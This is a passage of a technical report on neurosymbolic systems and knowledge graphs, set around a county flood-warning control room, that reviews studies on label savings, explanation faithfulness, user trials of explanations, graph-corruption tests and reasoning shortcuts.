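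Averaged over five random splits, NeuPSL matched the baseline or did slightly worse with all the labels. With 5% of them, it raised accuracy from 64.6% to 66.1% on Citeseer and from 75.0% to 78.9% on Cora. By the same rough method as for DRAGON, the baseline would need about 6.5% of the labels on Citeseer and 8% on Cora to match it. This would save about 30 and 45 labels, respectively, if every paper outside the validation and test sets counts as training data. The results on Cora varied by about three points between splits, nearly as much as the gain. Each split also set aside 200 labelled papers for validation, more than the 75 to 106 that the networks learned from at the smallest budget.

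The saving was much larger where the rule was exact. In another task, the network learned to read handwritten digits from 600 pictures, and the rule was addition of pairs of digits. With 30 labelled pictures, the baseline read 75.4% of digits correctly and the network trained with the rule read 96.8%. The baseline needed around 240 labels to do as well, even though it had first trained on the unlabelled pictures. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) reports the same pattern for sums of three digits. The hybrids' lead was largest with 5% of the training data, and larger than on tasks without such a direct arithmetic rule. However, the purely neural systems did better on a measure of how well confidence matches accuracy, even when they were less accurate, which matters to a dispatcher who acts on any warning above 0.7.

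In a third kind of task, a rule improved consistency without saving many labels. The network had to draw the lowest-weight path across a video game map, and the rule required the path to be unbroken. With 10% of the labels, the rule raised the share of unbroken paths from 9% to 35%, but the share of correct paths only from 2.6% to 4.3%.

### Learning a rule from a few satellite images

Hillerström and Burghouts built a system, Propper, that had to recognise satellite images of a vehicle on a bridge. This task is harder than recognising a person next to a car, and closer to the control room's. Propper used two relations, "on" and "close to", and the output of a pre-trained object detector, which marks vehicles and bridges with a degree of confidence. It then searched for a short rule that separated the images with the pattern from those without. It had no knowledge graph, and nobody wrote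 the rule in advance.

The researchers trained on one, two, four or eight labelled images of each kind, repeating each with five random draws. Propper did best, ahead of a support vector machine (a standard method that predates deep learning) and a small graph neural network. When the data contained flawed detections, the graph neural network's F1 score fell to zero. In the test with people and cars, Propper averaged 0.947 and the support vector machine 0.668.

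Propper needs so few labels because it has few candidate rules to choose from. Once the detector has found the vehicles and bridges, Propper has little left to learn except how they combine. The label count excludes the labels used to train the detector, though all the systems benefited from them equally. The baselines are weak, since a small neural network trained on sixteen images is unlikely to do well. They also do not include a pre-trained model that handles both images and text, which could be asked "is there a vehicle on a bridge?" The satellite test had only 11 positive images, so each one shifts the share of patterns found by nine percentage points.

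### A rule that did not help more when labels were scarce

If built-in knowledge replaces labels, its benefit should grow as labels become scarcer. Protopapadakis and colleagues set out to test this in September 2026, with the most careful design of the rule-only studies. Their rule is that each example's embedding in the network should lie closer to a typical point for its own class than to the typical point of any other class. Each typical point starts as the average of the labelled examples in its class. A constraint loss enforces the rule during training, and an optional extra step also uses the distances to help determine the final answer.

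They tested the rule on four scenes with 9 to 16 kinds of ground cover, using separate areas for training and testing. The full system lowered the F1 score on Salinas by 0.62 percentage points but raised it by 1.59 points on Pavia University, 5.49 on Indian Pines and 8.82 on Botswana. Nearly all the gain came from the training penalty, and the extra step added less than a point at best.

For the scarcity test, they trained 2,240 networks with between 2 and 20 labels per class. They used five draws of labels, and each larger set contained the smaller ones. Averaged over the four scenes, the gains were:

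| Labels per class | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in F1 (points) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The gain was always positive but did not grow steadily as labels became scarcer. Trend lines fitted for each combination of network size and test area showed a larger gain with fewer labels in 22 of 32 cases, but the trend was not statistically significant for any of the four network sizes. The scene mattered more than the number of labels. The rule helped on Botswana at all seven label counts but did harm on Salinas at six of them. The training schedule also mattered. In the scarcity test, which gave each network a fixed 150 training steps, the gain on Botswana was only 1.1 to 2.9 points.

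This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the benefit of a rule. It is weaker evidence against knowledge graphs, because this rule brings in no outside knowledge. The typical points come from the same few labels the network already has, and with two labels per class they are poor estimates. The researchers also used the same rule strength for every scene, which made the comparison cleaner but may have understated what tuning could achieve.

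The gains over the neural baselines in the studies with more than one label budget are as follows, in percentage points:

| Test | Knowledge | Fewest labels | Most labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN, promoters | Hand-written rules | about 20 | about 4 |
| KBANN, splice junctions | Hand-written rules | about 20 | about −2 |
| DRAGON, CosmosQA | Knowledge graph | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| DRAGON, PIQA | Knowledge graph | 5.9 | 1.7 |
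| NeuPSL, Citeseer | One rule over citation links | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| NeuPSL, Cora | One rule over citation links | 3.9 | −0.4 |
| NeuPSL, single digits | Rule of addition | 21.5 | −0.4 |
| Class rule, four scenes | One rule, no outside knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the two DRAGON rows involve a knowledge graph in the full sense. The largest gains come from rules that experts had already worked out or that hold without exception, such as addition, and few facts about a county are that dependable.

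### Against large pre-trained models

Every baseline in the table was trained for its task, and only RoBERTa had also learned from large amounts of general data. Stein and colleagues ran the most direct test against large pre-trained models, comparing trained hybrids with hybrids given instructions instead, though neither used a knowledge graph. The trained hybrids did better on digits, formulas and leaves, but part of that advantage may not hold outside the benchmark.

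The researchers also added random noise to the pictures, too faint to make them harder for a person to read. On the formulas, the trained hybrids lost 21 points and the instructed ones 6, so a 25-point lead for the trained hybrids would shrink to about 10. On the leaves, the trained hybrids lost 11 points and the instructed ones 6. Stein and colleagues conclude that the trained networks had partly memorised the peculiarities of their dataset.

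They also looked at the cases that the trained hybrid got right and the instructed one got wrong. On the leaves, the trained network identified the intended features, such as the shape of the leaf's edge, in only 16% of these cases. On family relationships, it found the right facts in none of them. The labels taught the network to answer that benchmark correctly, which saves labelled data only if the county's messages closely resemble the benchmark.

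The lead on digits also looks smaller when measured per digit. At adding five handwritten digits, the trained hybrids were 11 points better than a model not trained on the task, but a single misreading usually makes the sum wrong. If errors are independent, the gap is only two or three points per digit. That model was therefore almost certainly far above the 75% that NeuPSL's baseline reached with 30 labels. Most of the 21-point gain from the rule of addition disappears once the county can use such a model.

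Explicit rules can still make a pre-trained model more accurate, but this is a different benefit from saving labels. Dickens and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 300 puzzles about the order of objects, with two worked examples in the instructions. It solved 71% when it answered directly, 75% when it reasoned step by step, and 91% when it translated each puzzle into rules for a program to solve. Stein and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on questions about family relationships held up over longer chains of reasoning when a program did the reasoning, and fell when the model did it alone. Both tests used hardly any labels, so the rules could not have saved many. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap is probably narrower now.

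The case for using knowledge graphs to save labels is strongest where general training data is scarce, as with weld scans or images with 200 colour bands. Stein and colleagues accept that training may still be necessary there, and recommend starting from a pre-trained model, which needs much less data than starting from scratch. Marra and colleagues suggest that built-in knowledge might also let a small, cheap network do the job in applications that don't justify a full foundation model. In both situations, the useful experiment would compare the same pre-trained or small model with and without the graph, using several amounts of labelled data. Among these studies, DRAGON comes closest to that experiment, but its language model is from 2019 and its graph holds everyday knowledge that larger models have probably since learned from text.

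Before anyone writes a triple, the control room can run the part of the test that takes the least work. It can try a current model first with written instructions, then with 250 and 500 labelled messages, and measure how far it falls short of 85%. The graph can save only the labels still needed to reach that target.

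## The explanations a hybrid can give, and whether people can use them

A knowledge graph that doesn't reduce the need for labeled data may still be worth building if it helps a dispatcher decide whether to act on a warning. Whether it helps depends largely on the kind of explanation, because some kinds only appear to describe what the system computed.

### Five explanations of one warning

Suppose the system warns that a flood at Mill Bridge may cut off St Anne. Depending on the design, the dispatcher could see any of five things next to the warning.

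A graph neural network such as QA-GNN can show its attention weights, the numbers by which each node multiplies its neighbours' messages. The network already computes these weights, so they take no extra work to produce. A display could draw them as thick and thin lines, with 0.7 on the link from Route 9 to St Anne and 0.1 on the link from a bus stop. But a large weight has little effect if the message it multiplies is close to zero, and the model may have based its answer on the input text alone.

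An explanation path would run from Mill Bridge to Route 9 to St Anne. The method that needs the least computation searches for the shortest chain between Mill Bridge and St Anne after the network has answered. This search uses nothing from inside the network, so it finds the same chain whatever the network computed.

Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024) derive paths from the network itself in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*. Their system, TxGNN, is a graph neural network that predicts which existing drugs might treat a disease. A small extra network determines whether to block each link's message and replace it with a fixed list of numbers. Its training rewards blocking as many links as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original. Each link gets a score between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 form the paths. In the Mill Bridge case, blocking the bus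 stop link might change the probability of a warning from 0.72 to 0.71, so that link would be removed, while blocking the Route 9 link might lower the probability to 0.10, so that link would be kept.

A rule miner's explanation is a learned rule and how often it has held. For example, the miner might have found that in 18 of 20 past bridge floods, the hospital on the bridge's road lost access. The dispatcher would see the rule, its confidence of 0.9 and the triples that match it. This gives the dispatcher reason to expect that St Anne will lose access, but it doesn't establish that the hospital has no other road.

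A symbolic layer can print a full trace:

1. The network reads the message as a flood report, with probability 0.8.
2. The network reads the place as Mill Bridge, with probability 0.9.
3. The graph contains (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 9).
4. The graph contains (Route 9, only access to, St Anne Hospital).
5. The rule for cut-off buildings applies, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Finally, the system can show the retrieved facts with their sources. The dispatcher sees the two triples, each with a link to the county's road register and the date of the last check. This makes the facts easy to verify, but it doesn't show how the system used them.

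### Faithful, plausible, complete

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the system computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks sensible to a person. It is complete if the output can be derived from the explanation alone. An explanation can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose a clerk has mistakenly entered a garden footbridge in the knowledge graph as the only access to St Anne hospital. When the footbridge floods, the system issues a warning with a faithful and complete trace, but anyone who knows the hospital would find it absurd. A dispatcher who noticed this could go straight to the wrong triple. For a warning about Mill Bridge, an explanation that showed only (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 9) would be faithful but incomplete, because the warning also depends on the hospital having no other road.

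Suppose the system warned because of Route 9, but the screen explains the warning by showing that St Anne itself stands on a flood plain. The explanation is plausible, because the dispatcher would find it convincing, and complete, because the fact might be enough to justify a warning. But it is unfaithful, because the system never used that fact. A shortest path added as an explanation after the network has answered could be unfaithful in the same way.

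People can be poor judges of what mattered to a model. *SalKG* (2021) describes a test with a question-answering model that used knowledge graphs. Ten annotators scored paths from each graph on a scale of 0 to 2 for how useful they were in reaching the model's answer. These scores did not align strongly with whether the graph had mattered to the model. The test is rough, because a graph can contain hundreds of paths and the annotators saw only three from each.

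### What each coupling can promise

The way a designer joins the graph to the network limits which of these properties an explanation can have.

| Coupling | Explanation it can give | What the explanation reliably covers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph as input to the network | Attention weights, or paths | Nothing, without a separate test | How text and links together led to the answer |
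| Rule as a training penalty | A path added afterwards | Nothing, because no rule runs when the message arrives | The whole decision |
| Symbolic layer | Full trace | Every step from the network's outputs to the warning | How the network reached those outputs |
| Rules mined from the graph | The rule, its confidence and the matching triples | Why the program proposed the link | Whether the pattern holds in this case |

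Marra and colleagues regard systems with a symbolic layer as interpretable by design only if the reasoning stays reasonably short and each symbol means the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. They describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. During training it can learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, because the right action is the same for both. A trace would then show "red light, so stop" with a pedestrian in the road. If engineers reuse the same network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, that vehicle will not stop for the pedestrian. Every step of the trace follows the rules in both vehicles, but the network has represented the pedestrian as a red light.

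*Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) proposes extending the explanation into the network in two stages. The first finds a smallest set of network outputs that guarantees the symbolic decision. The second finds, for each of those outputs, a smallest part of the raw input that guarantees it.

For "water rising at Mill Bridge", the first stage would return the flood reading and the place. The second might return the words "water rising" for the flood and "Mill Bridge" for the place. For the false alarm "resurfacing finished at Mill Bridge", the second stage might return the bridge's name as sufficient for the network to report a flood. The dispatcher could then see that the network had learned to associate the name with floods, which the ordinary trace does not show. The two stages keep the work manageable because the method examines each network output separately and skips those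 the decision did not need.

### How explainable 191 published systems are

Researchers often claim that hybrids are interpretable, but few published systems are transparent from input to output. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, sorted 191 studies from 2013 onwards by whether a person can read what passes between the network and the symbolic part, and whether they can follow how the system reaches its decision.

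| Explainability | Studies |
|---|---|
| Low | 74 |
| Medium-low | 110 |
| Medium | 3 |
| Medium-high | 1 |
| High | 3 |

The two lowest groups hold 184 of the 191 studies, or 96%. All three studies in the top group use logical neural networks, in which each unit stands for a piece of a logical formula and computes how true it is. One unit might stand for "X is flooding and X carries R". This transparency depends on the inputs. Another team's study, which used such a network for entity linking but took some of its inputs from an ordinary deep network, was rated medium. Zhang and Sheng also found that studies that put rules into the loss function had not made their models more interpretable.

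The scale is severe, and even a system that recognises concepts such as digits in pictures and then applies explicit rules to them falls in the lowest group. Zhang and Sheng rated it low because the recognition is hidden in the network's weights. The control room's symbolic layer would probably rate little higher, although a dispatcher could read and check every step after the first two. The ratings are based on reading papers, so they show how transparent the designs are, not whether anyone found the explanations useful.

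### A medical system with complete traces

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, 2026) describes a program that produces unusually thorough traces. It starts from the scores of a medical reasoner that uses a knowledge graph and needs no training, so no part of the decision is hidden in a trained network. For each patient and candidate disease, it lists the evidence, the rules it applied, the conclusions and the recommended actions. It can recommend a dengue test, for example, only if evidence about dengue is still unresolved and an approved catalogue contains the test.

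Das ran it on 11,289 patients from six datasets on dengue, malaria and influenza. With three candidate diseases for each patient, this produced 33,867 traces, all of them complete, meaning that no required field was empty. Das also planted 450 single faults in traces, such as a rule that does not exist or a false statement about the patient. A checking program caught all 450 and accepted all 90 unaltered traces.

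Another of his experiments shows that a formally sound trace can support a questionable recommendation. The program normally distinguishes evidence that nobody collected from evidence that is only partly recorded. Das made the program treat both as missing in 90 traces, and the recommended actions changed in 20. In ten dengue traces, a partly recorded sign of thickening blood was treated as missing, and the program recommended fluids and rest instead of urgent review. When Das replayed the rules, they reproduced every change, so a reader looking for a broken step would have found none. The control room could make the same mistake by treating "no report about the back road" as "the back road is open".

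In 12,117 of the roughly 1.7 million evidence records behind the traces, the entry for whether evidence was available also conflicted with the entry for how fully the program had represented it.

Das claims only that people can audit the system. He writes, "Clinical correctness and utility remain unestablished." Two clinicians reviewed the recommendation policy, but they did not review the diagnoses or any effect on patients. His earlier paper on the underlying reasoner, *Training-Free Clinical Reasoning through Medical Ontologies and Cognitive Mapping* (2026), makes similarly limited claims and offers its reporting functions as software for later research.

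### When people rate explanations

Most research on explainable AI doesn't involve users. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which 128 (0.7%) included any kind of study with people.

Studies of graph explanations that involve people often ask for their opinions. For *KGExplainer* (2024), researchers showed respondents four explanations for each of 20 predicted family relationships and asked which best showed why the model had made its prediction. One explanation consisted of single facts, two of paths, and one of a small connected piece of the graph, which received 65 of the 78 votes. The respondents saw only drawings of the explanations and could not know what the model had computed, so their votes are good evidence that the connected piece is plausible but no evidence that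 it is faithful to the model.

In *Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025), four physicians rated 60 graph-based explanations of diagnoses, giving them average scores of 4.3 out of 5 for medical soundness, 4.2 for clarity and 4.1 for fit with the patient. In *QA2Explanation* (2020), 80 people rated answers from a knowledge graph with and without explanations. They were more willing to accept the answers that came with explanations, which is an improvement only if those answers were right.

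Asking people to judge the answer is more informative. In *Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023), online workers used the system's evidence to judge whether each of 1,200 answers was correct. When they felt certain, they were right 79% of the time.

*GRainsaCK* (2025) tests whether an explanation helps someone predict a system's output. A verifier guesses the output from the input, first without the explanation and then with it, and the score is the change in correctness. For example, if the system's answer is St Anne, and a colleague first guesses another hospital but switches to St Anne after seeing the explanation, the explanation has helped. The software uses a language model as the verifier, which makes large tests easier to run, but people may need different help from an explanation than a language model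 does.

### The TxGNN trial

Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN's paths, which run through genes and related diseases, on people who might use them. For a rare disorder of water balance, one path led through a gene, congestive heart failure and a second gene to the drug amyl nitrite. The paths also passed a first test of faithfulness, since the model did almost as well with only the 15% of links it had scored above 0.5.

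The participants were five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two people with experience as pharmacists. Each judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were correct. They saw some predictions with paths and others with only the model's confidence score. With paths, their accuracy was 46% higher (p = 0.044) and their own confidence was 49% higher (p = 0.004), but they took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

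Some of the 46% improvement in accuracy may come from a greater willingness to accept predictions, which was usually the right decision in this sample. Because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, a participant who accepted all of them would have scored 75%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a 46% improvement means that participants without paths scored 68% at most, and less if the figure is in percentage points. If both conditions had the same mix of right and wrong predictions, the experts without paths therefore did worse than someone who accepted every prediction. Only the four wrong predictions tested whether the paths helped experts spot errors, and they gave just 48 judgements across both conditions.

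The researchers also didn't adjust their tests for the number of outcomes. With three outcomes, a common adjustment lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. The gains in confidence and thinking time would still be significant, but the gain in accuracy would not. Huang and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend a larger one. The pilot also compared showing people paths with giving them no explanation, so it can't show whether a few sentences of text would have worked as well.

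### Better decisions or only more trust

A useful explanation makes people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites a review of 370 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. A dispatcher using a warning system therefore has to do better than both an unaided dispatcher and the system alone.

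The best controlled comparison of graphs and text comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*. They used argument maps, in which a language model's reasons are nodes and lines show which reasons support or oppose a conclusion. These maps look similar to paths through a knowledge graph, though they are not the same thing, and they raise the same question for the reader. The 204 online participants answered either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. Each person gave an answer, read the AI's reasoning as a graph or as text with the same content, and could then change the answer. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the AI's reasoning led to a wrong answer.

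On the verbal puzzles, people with graphs followed the AI's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often, and 20 points less often on the hard ones. But on the visual puzzles, the graphs made people 19 points more likely to reject the AI's correct answers and 23 points less likely to replace a wrong answer with the right one.

Yet they found the graphs less satisfying than text on the verbal puzzles, where the graphs helped, and more satisfying on the visual ones. Wang and colleagues think a diagram helps when its structure matches that of the problem. The chain from the bridge to the hospital is structured like a verbal puzzle, so a graph may suit it. To check whether a photograph shows a flooded bridge, a dispatcher probably needs the water outlined in the picture.

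Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, found a similar gap between the explanation people preferred and the one that helped them most. They showed 66 people the same kind of book recommendation with three explanations: a sentence, a graph of related books, and a chart of how much each feature had counted. The graph was the most common first choice, with 29 votes, but people understood the recommendation better with the sentence (p = 0.046). The study measured understanding by whether participants agreed with statements about how the system worked, which is a fairly weak test.

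More explanation does not always help experts either. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) gave 28 clinicians increasing amounts of explanation for an AI's breast cancer assessments, but neither the clinicians' trust nor their accuracy rose consistently.

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (Li, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct warning for builders of graph systems. The system it studies, LinkQ, uses a language model to turn a question into a formal query, runs the query on a knowledge graph, and draws the query as a small graph. Fourteen practitioners tried LinkQ on a set of questions, including some it tended to get wrong. The researchers told them about the errors beforehand and marked the risky parts of the screen with caution icons.

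Participants still trusted wrong answers, and some invented circumstances that would make them right. Experts in knowledge graphs inspected the drawn query closely, but they tended to believe the answer if the query matched what they would have written. One was certain of the answer before running the query. The study had no comparison group, so it can't measure how much the drawing added to this trust. But it does show how an expert might be misled at Mill Bridge, since the correct query, "hospitals whose only access is a road that Mill Bridge carries", returns a false alarm if the county forgot to enter the back road.

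Seven of the 14 participants followed links to the sources, and four accepted answers without checking them. Sources may be the most useful addition, judging by a large experiment on language-model answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises the results: explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while people relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the answers in that experiment did not explain how the sources supported them. A rule trace could explain this for the control room, because it shows which triples each step of the warning depends on, and each triple can link to its entry in the road register.

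## Testing whether an explanation reflects the computation

A dispatcher can check every triple cited for a warning against the road register and still not know whether the system used those triples. Finding out requires changing the graph or the system and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Most of these perturbation tests need only the finished system and some computer time. They don't show whether the network recognised the right things in the message, which usually has to be checked against human labels.

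### Removing the cited links

The simplest test is to delete the links the explanation cites and run the same message again. Suppose a graph neural network gives the warning for St Anne a probability of 0.72, and its explanation cites the chain through Route 9. If the probability falls to 0.10 without those two links, the output depended on them. If it falls only to 0.70, the system reached its answer some other way, probably from the text of the message.

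Deleting any link may disturb the network a little, so the tester also needs to delete the same number of randomly chosen links nearby. If, to use invented numbers, deleting the cited links cancels 150 of 200 warnings and deleting random links cancels 10, the explanations pick out links that matter. If the figures were 25 and 20, the explanations would be little better than a random choice.

A warning can remain after the deletion even though the explanation was correct. If the graph records the same road as both "Route 9" and "the hospital road", deleting one chain leaves the other in place. The reverse test, which deletes everything except the cited links and checks whether the warning remains, helps here. TxGNN, the drug-repurposing system, passed a test of this kind when it kept only 15% of its links.

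If a symbolic layer applies the rule, deleting a triple that the rule needs should remove the warning, because the rule can no longer apply. The test can expose a programming error in that layer, but it doesn't show how the network read the message. If the designers used the rule only as a training penalty, deleting triples doesn't change the output, so any path shown on the screen fails the test.

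### Corrupting the whole graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, altered every link in the graph instead of a few. They had first trained two question-answering systems with ConceptNet, the graph of everyday knowledge, and frozen them so that neither could adapt to the changes. One system, MHGRN, is a predecessor of QA-GNN and explains its answers by showing the paths with the largest attention weights.

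They corrupted the graph in four simple ways. The first swaps the relations of two triples, which in the county's graph could make Mill Bridge the "only access to" Route 9. The second replaces each relation with the least plausible one available, the third redirects each link to an unrelated node, and the fourth deletes all but ten of the graph's links. The table gives MHGRN's accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

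| What the frozen system received | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Links redirected | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Zeros in place of the graph module's output | 54.0 | 66.4 |
| For comparison: language model without a graph | 53.4 | 62.0 |

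On OpenBookQA, the graph seems to add six points, and 5.6 of them remain when the graph has only ten links left. With no information from the graph (the row with zeros), the system still scored 66.4%, so 4.4 of the six points didn't depend on the graph when the system answered. Training with the graph module attached probably changed the language model so that it answered better on its own. The graph path shown to the user can't be the reason for that part of the gain.

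On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, every simple corruption removed the whole gain and accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, so the system did use the links there. But MHGRN kept more than half of its gain under the fifth corruption, for which Raman and colleagues trained a program to replace relations one by one. They rewarded the program when the frozen system still answered correctly, and limited it to replacements that made the triples implausible. A separate model, which rates how likely a triple is to be true from 0 to 1, gave the original graph 0.94 and the corrupted one 0.31.

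The program searched for false graphs with which the system still performed well, so the result shows that such graphs exist, not that any false graph would work. Their existence is still a problem for the explanations. For a question about a man who wanted his cards to be more personal than printed ones, the original path to the right answer said that "print" is an antonym of "handwritten", while the path in the corrupted graph said that "print" does not desire "handwritten". A system that answers correctly with such paths isn't using the relation as a reader would assume.

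The effect of corrupting the graph also depends on the system. Raman and colleagues ran the test on two recommenders, which use a graph of items to predict what a person will choose. They measured the percentage chance that a system ranks an item the person chose above one they didn't, so guessing scores 50. On a music dataset, KGCN scored 56.0 with the original graph and 55.9 when every item had random neighbours. RippleNet fell from 56.2 to 51.0, close to the 50.8 of a system without a graph. They suggest that RippleNet is more sensitive because it takes account of the direction of links. Passing the test with one design is therefore no evidence that another would pass, even with the same graph and task.

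They also asked three people to rate MHGRN's paths on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original paths scored 0.36 for making sense on both benchmarks. For relevance to the question and answer, they scored 0.08 on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, and the corrupted paths scored about the same, 0.12 and 0.10. The raters agreed only slightly, and they saw the best path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, which may have lowered the scores. These ratings measure how plausible the paths are, while the evidence about faithfulness comes from the corrupted graphs.

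Both question-answering systems used BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, so the percentages don't apply to QA-GNN, DRAGON or a current model that reads triples as text. The same procedure can be used on those systems and takes little effort. The control room would need to corrupt a copy of its graph, rerun its test messages and compare the results.

### Replacing the graph module with a counter

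A tester can also leave the graph intact and replace the part of the system that processes it with something too simple to reason over chains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *GNN Is a Counter?* for the family of systems that includes MHGRN and QA-GNN.

They first tested which parts of three existing modules were unnecessary by retraining them with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards removal. Accuracy did not fall. None of the three needed its initial node embeddings. QA-GNN also did not need the relevance scores that its language model assigns to each node, although it still uses those scores to choose which nodes to retrieve. The weights that encode the types of links and nodes were much harder to remove.

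The researchers then built a replacement, the graph soft counter, which keeps only those types. A tiny network gives each link one number between 0 and 1, based on its relation and on whether its two ends come from the question, the answer or elsewhere. In each of two rounds, every link adds its number to that of the node it comes from, and every node then takes the sum of the results from its incoming links. The final number of the node representing the text goes directly into the score for that answer choice.

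Suppose the text node links to Mill Bridge with a weight of 0.5 and to the hospital, St Anne, with a weight of 0.4. The bridge and the hospital are linked with a weight of 0.3 in both directions. All nodes start at zero.

- After the first round, Mill Bridge has 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and St Anne has 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.
- In the second round, the text node receives (0.5 + 0.8) + (0.4 + 0.7) = 2.4.
- Without the link between bridge and hospital, it would receive (0.5 + 0.5) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1.8.

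The link raises the score for St Anne by 0.6. Any other link of the same type would do the same, whether or not it is true, because the counter has no information about which bridge or hospital is involved.

The table compares the modules when each works with the same language model, RoBERTa-large. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Graph module | Trainable numbers | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
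| None | 0 | 68.7 | 64.8 |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.1 | 66.9 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| Graph soft counter | 3,000 | 74.5 | 70.3 |

The counter's lead is small. On the official CommonsenseQA test, whose answers are not public, it scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%. Results on OpenBookQA varied by more than two points between training runs of the same language model, so the safer conclusion is that the counter matches the larger modules. An even simpler version, which counts the links of each kind and passes the counts to a small network, reached 74.1% on CommonsenseQA.

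The counter also did best with only the nodes that the question and answer mention. In the Mill Bridge case, Route 9 would not be in its graph, so it could not follow the chain from the bridge to the hospital. On these two benchmarks, the gain from the graph doesn't require reasoning over several links. Part of the reason may be that CommonsenseQA's questions and answers come from ConceptNet, so a link between a word in the question and a word in the answer may partly reveal which answer the question was written for.

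The pruning results make it more likely that QA-GNN itself counts links, because the parts that survived are the ones needed for counting. They don't prove it, since two systems can reach the same accuracy in different ways. The results also don't show that counting would be enough for the county. For example, counting links between the bridge and the hospital can't identify which hospital loses its only road, because there are no such links. If a builder's own system does no better than a counter on such questions, the builder should doubt any path it displays.

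The counter is easy to explain because one can print every number and follow the additions. This explanation would be faithful, but a dispatcher would learn only that a link of a certain type exists.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The tests so far change the graph, so they can't detect errors the network makes before it uses the graph, when it turns a photograph or a message into concepts such as "flood" or "Mill Bridge".

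For example, the driving system's rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and its training labels record only whether the car should stop. Its network can therefore learn to swap the two concepts, representing pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

| In the picture | Right action | What the network reports | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither | Go |
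| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Red light only | Stop |
| Both | Stop | Both | Stop |

The network makes no error on any picture, so training does not correct this reasoning shortcut. The county could have the same problem with a rule that closes a road if it is flooded or if a tree has fallen on it. A network that swaps the two would close the right roads, but the dispatcher would send a pump to a road blocked by a tree.

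*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes several factors that determine whether a task allows shortcuts and that a builder can examine. The rule matters most, because the network can replace one combination of concepts with another that leads to the same answer. If M combinations lead to the same answer, there are M^M ways to map them onto each other without changing it. In the driving rule, three combinations lead to "stop" and one to "go", which gives 3^3 × 1^1 = 27 mappings. One of them is correct, so the rule allows 26 shortcuts, even if the training pictures include every combination.

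For other rules, the training data can remove some shortcuts. Suppose a network learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading of all four digits, because 5 + 5 = 10 holds only if the 5 is read as a 5, and the other sums then determine the 3, the 4 and the 2.

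The network's design matters too. If the detector for red lights could see only the traffic light, and the detector for pedestrians only the road, neither could respond to the other's object, and all 26 shortcuts would disappear. But someone would have to supply the position of every traffic light and pedestrian in the picture, or trust another program to find them. Designers can also change what training rewards, for example by requiring the network to redraw the picture from its concepts.

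Developers can estimate the number of possible shortcuts before training a network with a program called countrss, which translates the rule and the available labels into a logical formula whose solutions are the shortcuts. The program assumes that the network processes each object separately, so a low estimate doesn't show that a network processing the whole image at once has few possible shortcuts.

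The direct test after training is to compare the network's concepts with human labels. For the control room, a clerk would mark whether each message in a sample reports a flood and which bridge it names. At 120 messages an hour, 300 messages take two and a half hours. If the network gets all 300 right, its true error rate on such messages is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce at least one error in about 95% of such samples. The sample has to include rare cases, such as floods at bridges other than Mill Bridge, because a shortcut may show only there.

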